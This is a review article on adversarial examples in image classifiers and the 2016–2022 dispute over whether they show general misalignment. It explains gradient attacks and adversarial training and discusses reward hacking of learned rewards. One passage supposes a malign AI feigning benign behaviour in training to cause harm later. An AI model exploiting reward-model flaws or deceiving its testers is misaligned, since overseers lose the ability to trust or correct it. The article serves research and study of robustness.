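# Adversarial examples as evidence of general misalignment or of a narrow perception defect: the dispute of 2016 to 2022

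## What an adversarial example is and what the two readings claimed

An adversarial example is an input constructed so that a trained machine-learning model errs on it. The best-known examples are altered photographs. Someone shifts every pixel in a carefully chosen direction, by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a model that labeled the original a panda labels the altered version a gibbon. Researchers described such images for deep neural networks in 2013, and after more than a decade of work no image classifier resists them as well as people do.

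Between 2016 and 2022, researchers drew two different lessons from adversarial examples. On the misalignment reading, they show that learned models in general rely on features their designers never intended, and so will fail once something searches hard for inputs where those features conflict with the designers' intentions. On the narrow reading, they are a defect of particular vision models, and better data, training or architecture will remove it. Many people held some mixture of the two.

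### The finding of 2013

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The model computes the scores from these numbers using its weights, often millions of them, which are adjusted during training. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are on a labelled picture, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The training program repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, a method called gradient descent. Researchers then run the model on a test set of pictures that were not used in training, and the share it labels correctly is its test accuracy.

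Test accuracy is an average over pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures. It guarantees nothing about a picture that somebody went looking for. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the picture instead. Given a picture $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ and some wrong label $l$, they posed the problem

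$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The problem is to find the smallest change $r$, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, that makes the classifier output $l$ while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, a large network for classifying photographs, labels a column of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

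These networks often withstood random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same researchers added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51 percent right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero, because the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

The other surprise was transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, separately trained model. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of only 5.9 percent, against 2.4 percent for random noise of similar size. When they scaled the changes up by about half, the error rate rose to 43 percent, against 2.7 percent for noise. *Transferability in Machine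 Learning* (2016) tested transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm and used it to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, whose inner workings the attackers could not see. Transfer makes it hard to attribute the errors to accidents of a single training run, since such accidents should differ from run to run.

### Which inputs count

The term "adversarial example" has no agreed definition. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining it while helping to write the 2013 paper, and notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier the same year. Goodfellow prefers the definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. This definition doesn't require the change to be small, or require any change at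 all. One of Goodfellow's examples is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material".

Most of the research uses small changes to pictures whose labels are already known, because the old label still holds and a computer can do the scoring. If an attacker could submit anything, a person would have to look at each submission and decide the right label. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make by some chosen measure. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers estimate robust accuracy using certain strong attacks, and the true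 value may be lower than the published figure. Goodfellow called this setup a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but that does not model any real security problem.

### The linear explanation and the attacks built on it

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation without such pockets in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave largely linearly, so small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

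Take a score that is just a weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, with 3,072 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each input by at most 8/255, about 0.031. The attacker raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

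Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The effect is 55 times as large in the first case as in the second, although no pixel has moved any further. In general, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst-case effect grows as $\epsilon m n$ and the random effect as $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the ratio between them increases with the size of the picture. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388.

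A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any given picture its gradient can stand in for the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the change to the picture. The attacker computes the gradient as in training, but with respect to the picture rather than the weights. The attacker then moves each pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make a network label the panda a gibbon, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 that still left the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6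 percent in the wrong answers.

One step is crude if the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step carries it outside the budget. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart many times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at different points with nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

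The same paper gave adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, the form it has kept:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the average of these worst losses low, which is the outer part. In practice, the program alters a batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, takes one ordinary training step on the altered pictures, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated weights.

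Training on adversarial examples makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack with the usual limit on changes to each picture, its accuracy was 45.8 percent. Small networks did worse, and some gave every picture the same label. Training on random noise is much less effective than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of the full permitted size, and it still misclassified 86.2 percent of fast-gradient examples, compared with 17.9 percent for a network trained on adversarial examples.

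### Rival accounts of the cause

The linear explanation accounts for transfer, because if networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that works on one should work on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this using digits that both a deep network and a simple linear one misclassified. The two gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. When a deliberately non-linear model replaced the linear one, agreement was 54.3 percent.

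*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the claim by tracing exactly where a network's response changes slope along a line between a picture and its adversarial version. The two did not lie on one linear piece, and the adversarial direction crossed more changes of slope than a random direction did. Mądry and colleagues' results also count against it. If the loss were truly linear within the budget, a single step would be the best attack, yet their trained network kept 56.1 percent accuracy against one step and 45.8 percent against twenty. The strict version of the claim therefore looks false. The argument that many small pushes add up still holds, because it needs only rough agreement between the gradient and the network's actual response.

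*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) keeps some of that arithmetic but locates it inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that this happens because adversarial training makes a network drop the features that a small change can reverse, which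 leaves fewer features to represent.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the space of images. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed it along the gradient until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90 percent confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting set of "cats" spans. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, while real pictures of a class spanned between 10 and 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, which fits this explanation but does not show whether smaller sets cause robustness or the reverse.

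Gorton and Lewis write that the field still lacks a widely accepted explanation for why adversarial examples exist. The dispute between the two readings therefore has to rest on the effects of adversarial examples in different settings.

### Five questions

The early papers contained support for both readings, sometimes on the same page. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers had not learned the true concepts behind the labels and had built a "Potemkin village" that looks right only on naturally occurring data. They also called the flaw an opportunity and pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that resists attack. Breaking the dispute into questions that evidence can answer one at a time is helpful because someone may side with the misalignment reading on some questions and the narrow reading on others.

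| Question | Misalignment reading predicts | Narrow reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do the errors come from useful but unintended features or from random flaws? | Useful features: the patterns an attack manipulates also help the model on ordinary data | Random flaws left by limited data or imperfect training, of no use on new data |
| Do they occur outside vision? | Yes, in any domain where models learn from examples | Seldom or mildly, because the cause lies in pixels and in the networks that process them |
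| Do they survive more data, scale and new architectures? | Yes, even as ordinary accuracy becomes excellent | No; robust accuracy climbs towards ordinary accuracy |
| Do they appear when another system, not a human attacker, searches for high scores? | Yes; any strong enough search finds them | Seldom; they take a deliberate attacker working on the input |
| Does a classifier's error say anything about a system that pursues goals? | Yes; a learned goal can miss its target as a learned concept does | No; mislabelling a picture is a different kind of failure from pursuing the wrong end |

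Explanations of where the errors come from don't divide between the two readings as neatly as the table suggests. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the errors come from useful features. Their account explains transfer between models about as well as the linear one does, since two models trained on the same data will learn similar features. But if the errors come from patterns that a particular dataset happens to contain, a different dataset might fix them, which would fit the narrow reading.

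Evidence that seems to come from outside vision also needs care. In 2017 OpenAI could already cite attacks on game-playing agents, including one that made an agent move its Pong paddle down when it should have moved up. The attacker had altered the image of the game that the agent received, so this was still a failure of vision, though with worse consequences. Attacks on text or speech, or by a game opponent who makes only legal moves, are better tests of whether the problem extends beyond vision.

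Several groups of researchers hoped that more data and larger models would solve the problem of adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach", and expected larger networks trained by their method to get there. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, people working on AI safety had often assumed that the problem would go away as systems became more capable. Mądry and colleagues were relying on training aimed at the problem, while the safety researchers expected ordinary progress to solve it without any targeted work. By 2018 Goodfellow was disappointed on both counts, because the best defenses came from optimizing the benchmark directly and failed against kinds of changes the benchmark did not include.

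When another system searches for high scores, there is no human attacker and usually no small limit on how much the input can change. There is still a learned measure and a process that optimizes hard against it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. That is close to the central claim of the misalignment reading. But the paper mainly doubted that imperceptible changes matter much for security. Gilmer and colleagues had found no real case in which an attacker needs the change to be invisible, and they noted that an attacker could submit unaltered pictures until the classifier got one wrong. Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the OpenAI post, so the two readings map poorly onto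 two camps.

The step from classifiers to systems with goals is the hardest to test by experiment. OpenAI argued for it briefly in 2017, saying that the hard problem is getting agents far more intelligent than people to behave as their designers intended, and that adversarial examples show even simple algorithms already behaving in ways nobody intended. Salvatore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the number of possible inputs. They call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment" because in both cases good behaviour has to hold over an exponentially growing range of inputs, far too many to check, and they suspect that the general problem may be even harder. Both arguments also need the premise that a system can go wrong about what to aim for in the same way that it goes wrong about what it is looking at. Someone who holds the narrow reading can accept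 the results of every experiment on images and still reject that premise.

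## What researchers said adversarial examples showed, 2016 to 2019

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed accidents, which it defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers never intended. It described designers using one network's judgement as another system's goal. This arrangement weakens the objection that a classifier's mistakes, such as mislabelling a panda, are poor evidence about systems that pursue goals because the classifier itself pursues none.

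### When a classifier supplies the goal

Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. It learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. If the designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. They called this reward hacking and listed six ways it can arise, one of which involves adversarial examples. A sophisticated reward has to refer to abstract ideas, such as whether the robot has really achieved its task. Designers may have to train a neural network to recognise these, and neural networks have adversarial examples. If a learned reward depends on many inputs, an agent may be able to exploit "pathologically high values" along a single dimension.

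Suppose a robot is trained to raise the tidiness score that a network gives to photographs of an office. If some odd arrangement of chairs scores higher than a clean room, and the robot finds it by chance, training will make the robot produce that arrangement more often. The robot finds the network's error by trial and error, while someone attacking an image classifier can find one by using its gradient. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", and that the reward function is at a disadvantage because it is usually fixed and can't respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the first system rates highly and a person rates low. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks.

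"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested adversarial training for the learned parts of a reward, but warned that adversarial examples are "just one manifestation of reward hacking". A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could, for example, close its eyes. This wouldn't fool a classifier, since a black image contains no mess, so even a perfectly robust network wouldn't prevent it.

Amodei and colleagues put reward hacking among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", because the designer chose the wrong objective. That classification fits learned rewards a little awkwardly. A reward network with adversarial examples has learned imperfectly, so the narrow reading's remedy of more data or better training might still repair it. They had no experiment to settle the matter, and wrote only that learned rewards "may be vulnerable".

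Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used the panda picture in a talk the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Taylor presented it as a present-day case of "edge cases that still satisfy the goal". For example, a system told to make a sandwich might make a toxic one, or one too small to eat. Taylor expected such cases to become more common and more dangerous as systems search through more possible solutions than people can consider.

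The toxic sandwich and the altered panda are less alike than they seem. A toxic sandwich is still a sandwich, and the fault lies in an instruction that left out something the person wanted. The altered panda, however, is not a gibbon in any sense of the word. The two cases are alike only when a system's goal is to make a sandwich detector report a sandwich, and then Taylor's argument is the same as Amodei and colleagues'.

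### A practice problem for safety research

In OpenAI's February 2017 post, Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang and three co-authors claimed, more broadly and with less argument, that simple algorithms "can already behave in surprising ways that we do not intend". They recommended adversarial examples as a safety problem that researchers could work on immediately and that was hard enough to deserve a serious effort. They asked for help closing the gap "between what designers intend and how algorithms behave".

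That sentence about surprising behaviour could describe any software bug. The post makes a better argument when it explains why defense is hard. A model that resists attack has to give a good output for every possible input, while ordinary models work well on only a very small part of the inputs they might receive. Researchers also lacked the theory to prove that a defense rules out a whole set of adversarial examples. Both difficulties would apply to any learned system whose rare failures are serious, so image classifiers and advanced agents share them even if their failures have different causes. The dangers the post described in detail were ordinary security problems, such as stickers that make a car misread a stop sign.

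### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that a powerful system needs to behave well on every input, not just on average, because a single failure could quickly do irreversible harm. Christiano thought the difficulty of controlling the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with the methods of the time might turn out to be impossible.

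Christiano then narrowed the problem by dividing failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or, like software with a security hole, serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Benign failures could still be disastrous where the stakes are high, but they don't systematically work against human values. Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but hoped that eliminating malign ones might be feasible.

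By this test, the misclassified panda is a benign failure. The network labels it "gibbon" but doesn't go on to act skilfully on that label, and any intelligence in the attack is the attacker's. So a misclassified image is not direct evidence that any system will fail malignly.

Christiano suggested one way to fill in that step. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error. The error would be harmless by itself, but the search turns it into capable pursuit of the wrong thing. Christiano gave this as a case where the line between malign and benign is unclear. The cleaning robot has the same problem, with a tidiness score in place of the model of human preferences.

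A weaker connection needs no search over strategies. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research done at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, applied the worry about the worst case to advanced systems in general, which might perform well in training and yet behave "unacceptably" on some input after release. It proposed that a model should always behave acceptably and earn a high reward on average. Image experiments show that good average performance does not guarantee acceptable behaviour on every input, but they can't show what the unacceptable behaviour would be.

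Searching for malign failures also differs from searching for adversarial images. Christiano considered training an adversary to find inputs that cause catastrophes, and imagined that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The twentieth would then take about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, while real use would keep producing situations that the adversary never reached. A capable system might also work against the search. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a malign system may have reason to pretend to be benign during training so that it can cause harm later. An image classifier has no such reason and does not hide its failures from testers. The Center therefore proposes estimating how likely a testing process is to hit a catastrophic input, even if the testers never hit one.

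Malign failures might be easier to catch in another way. Gradient descent makes a network good only at things that some part of it does during training. Christiano inferred that the mechanism behind a competent betrayal must also run during training, where researchers who can read the network's internal workings could find it. A network can misclassify an altered image of a panda without any such mechanism.

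Christiano was fairly optimistic about solving the image problem. In a later exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected flaws of this kind to survive large increases in computing power, Christiano guessed that classifying all altered pictures correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. This narrow reading of the image problem is compatible with his view that worst-case failures might make alignment impossible. An image classifier has to follow an intricate boundary between pandas and gibbons, but a system that only has to avoid catastrophe can keep a wide margin. If so, the image results may exaggerate how hard the safety problem is.

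### The security objection

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked who would carry out these attacks. They sorted attackers by which inputs they were free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | They found none |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
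| Any input that a person would take for a real one | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

In more than fifty papers on defenses, researchers had assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. Their usual example was a stop sign with a subtle pattern on it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs down.

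Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defense against small changes may do little against other changes. They tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which had withstood every attack that kept its changes within a set limit. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which required no information about the network's weights, design or training data. The median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six.

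These results did not clearly support either reading. Gilmer and colleagues denied that learned models are special in this respect, since attackers can also fool hand-written programs, and camouflage fools people. They argued that a determined search will find adversarial examples in any classifier that sometimes errs. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary test cases. This account makes adversarial images much less mysterious, which weakens the case that they are a sign of something deeply wrong with neural networks. But it does not reduce the concern about optimization pressure, because a system searching for high scores could exploit ordinary rare errors just as well as strange ones.

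Gilmer and the others had suggested that a model with fewer errors overall should be harder to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that attackers care whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by different models. The fast gradient sign method turns any picture into one particular altered copy, which an undefended network will almost certainly get wrong. Such copies are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, but anyone with the method can produce them at will.

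Whether a defense is worth having depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which a hardened network, less accurate on ordinary pictures, was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. That trade-off might be acceptable for a spam filter but would not be for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### Three reasons to study robustness

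By 2019, specialists had distinguished between different motives for their work. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, gave three common reasons for measuring a model's resistance to attack.

One reason to test systems against adversaries is that real attackers exist, though Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that few have much to gain from confusing self-driving cars. Another is that an adversary can reveal rare failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. When a strong adversary can't make a system fail, that is good evidence that it won't fail by chance. But an adversary's success doesn't show that the system is likely to fail by chance, since the adversary may have found inputs that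 would hardly ever occur at random.

Carlini and colleagues' remaining reason comes closest to the misalignment reading. On some tasks, models are more accurate than people on ordinary data but do no better than random guessing under attack. They took this to suggest a "fundamental difference" in how people and machines make decisions, one that ordinary test scores don't measure. Goodfellow had argued for such a difference in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*. He reasoned that adversarial examples transfer between models, so if human brains made the same mistakes, pictures that fool the models would be optical illusions for us as well. Later evidence complicates this argument, because people who see a picture only briefly do appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples. Two people can also recognise a panda by different features and still want the same things for it, so even a complete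 difference in perception would leave open whether models and people have different goals.

Carlini and colleagues also defended the small-change benchmark that Gilmer and colleagues had attacked. They agreed that it matches real threats poorly and that success on it doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere, but argued that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. For both readings, a low score is therefore better evidence than a high one.

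### Who called it a quirk?

On the strictest version of the narrow reading, adversarial examples are an oddity of vision models that routine engineering will remove. Most statements of that view come from people arguing against it. Goodfellow's post listed as myths the beliefs that adversarial examples don't matter in practice and that standard techniques for preventing overfitting would easily solve them, but named nobody who held either belief. He had tried several of those techniques, including averaging over many models, and none had worked. FAR.AI, also a critic of the view, claimed that safety researchers often expected the problem to solve itself.

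Researchers gave their views on the record to Douglas Heaven for *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a *Nature* feature of October 2019. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, considered the errors more worrying than quirks of an imperfect technology. He and his colleagues had found that unaltered photographs could also mislead the best classifiers, which took a mushroom for a pretzel and a dragonfly for a manhole cover. The article described networks as brittle, meaning that they perform brilliantly until they meet something unfamiliar. Brittleness is a broader problem than a defect of vision, but it doesn't imply that networks will pursue the wrong goals.

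Several of the others leaned towards the narrow reading in that they expected better designs to help, though none of them thought the flaw trivial. François Chollet of Google said there are "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks" and wanted to give them new abilities, such as writing their own algorithms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, traced the errors to the networks' lack of a good model of what matters in a scene. A person still sees a lion in a doctored picture because ears, tail and mane matter more than the exact shade of a pixel. Bengio thought machines would have to explore and experiment to learn this. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, favoured combining networks with hand-written rules.

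All three proposed changing the basic nature of the machine, which goes well beyond patching an image classifier. Pushmeet Kohli's group at DeepMind proposed something closer to ordinary engineering: building into the network a mathematical constraint that small changes to the input must not change the output. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint applies to this proposal, since the constraint would not protect against an attacker who makes large changes.

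Mądry and colleagues' confidence in 2017 that secure networks were within reach, and Christiano's guess about larger networks and more data, are better examples of people expecting a cure. Ilyas and colleagues were discussing the cause of the errors, not a cure, when they contrasted two possible worlds in 2019, one where adversarial examples are aberrations and one where they come from useful features.

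### Separate problems with a shared part

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the field into four areas and separated robustness from alignment. Their co-authors John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also helped write *Concrete Problems*. Robustness covered resistance to attackers and to rare events, and one example was malware that slips past a detector. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they asked researchers to look beyond small changes to inputs. Alignment covered giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue these safely.

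This division supports much of the narrow reading. Engineers can make a malware detector harder to fool without a theory of machines' goals, and doing so wouldn't teach a system to value human wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues named four technical difficulties in alignment: objectives are hard to specify, hard to optimize, easy to game and liable to have unintended consequences. They included adversarial robustness as a way to address gaming.

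*Concrete Problems* had listed resistance to adversarial examples among many possible remedies for reward hacking. Five years later, two of its authors were treating it as a key part of the solution. They argued that if one network represents what people value and another tries to maximize the score the first assigns, the second has an incentive to find and exploit the first one's errors, "similar to adversarial examples". They concluded that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust and that researchers should test them regularly for loopholes.

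The boundary was also unclear on the robustness side. Under that heading, Hendrycks and colleagues called for work on "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city. Such an assistant keeps its abilities but misdirects them, which is much closer to Christiano's malign failures than to a classifier mislabelling a panda.

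In 2023 FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a wide variety of current alignment proposals will fail if advanced systems remain exploitable.

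## Training on mislabelled images: the experiment of 2019

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues, a group at MIT that included Mądry, tested whether adversarial examples come from useful features or from random flaws. They used a standard attack on a trained network to alter pictures, labelled each one with the class the network now assigned to it, and trained a second network on the result. A person would call nearly all of these labels wrong, because the pictures look unchanged. Yet the second network classified most ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must contain something that helps to tell a cat from a truck.

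### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

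It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make it predict the opposite label.

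The definitions are easiest to apply to a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus the most an attacker can shift its value. For example, a feature with a usefulness of 0.3 that an attacker can shift by 0.5 has a usefulness under attack of $-0.2$.

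Ordinary training rewards any feature that agrees with the label. Nothing in the loss favours ears and tails over a faint texture that people never notice, so a network will use both. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ for cats and $-0.1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The best classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. An average cat then scores

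$$1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$$

An attacker who reduces the second number by 0.2 lowers the score by 8, and the classifier reports a dog. The same change to the first number lowers the score by only 0.2. The second number separates cats from dogs better than the first, so relying on it is not a mistake. In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier treat the second number as if it varied more than it does, and so give it less weight.

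Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to a "misalignment" between the measure of distance that limits the attacker and the one implied by how the data vary. This use of the word is narrower than in AI safety and doesn't involve goals.

### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network that never encounters them should be harder to attack. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They first trained a network adversarially. Its last step is a weighted sum of the numbers in its second-to-last layer, so those numbers are the features it uses. For each training picture $x$, they picked another training picture at random and altered it by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same numbers in the robust network as $x$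 did:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ maps a picture to the second-to-last layer. They gave the resulting picture $x_r$ the label of $x$. They had chosen the starting picture at random, so whatever else it contained had no connection with that label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network as the filter.

They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test pictures. They limited each attack on a CIFAR-10 picture to a straight-line distance of 0.5, which changes each pixel value by about 2/255 if spread evenly. These attacks are therefore weaker than the usual ones, which can change each value by up to 8/255.

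| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under attack, distance 0.25 | Under attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

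The third network was never attacked in training, but it withstood the weaker attack on nearly half of the test pictures. Since only the pictures had changed, this is evidence against the claim that a standard part of deep learning, such as gradient descent, causes the vulnerability regardless of the data. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the pictures probably didn't just encode the first network's weights. But the experiment doesn't show that the removed features were useful. To show that, the researchers needed a training set in which only the non-robust features helped predict the labels.

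### Relabelling the pictures

They began with an ordinary network and a training picture, say of a cat. They chose a new class at random, say "truck", and used projected gradient descent to find a small change that made the network classify the cat as a truck:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

$L$ is the network's loss when the target class $t$ counts as correct, and $\epsilon$, the limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, was 0.5. The researchers labelled the altered cat picture "truck", then altered and relabelled every other picture in the same way, choosing each target class at random. The visible contents of a picture therefore gave no information about its new label. A new network trained on this set classified 63.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

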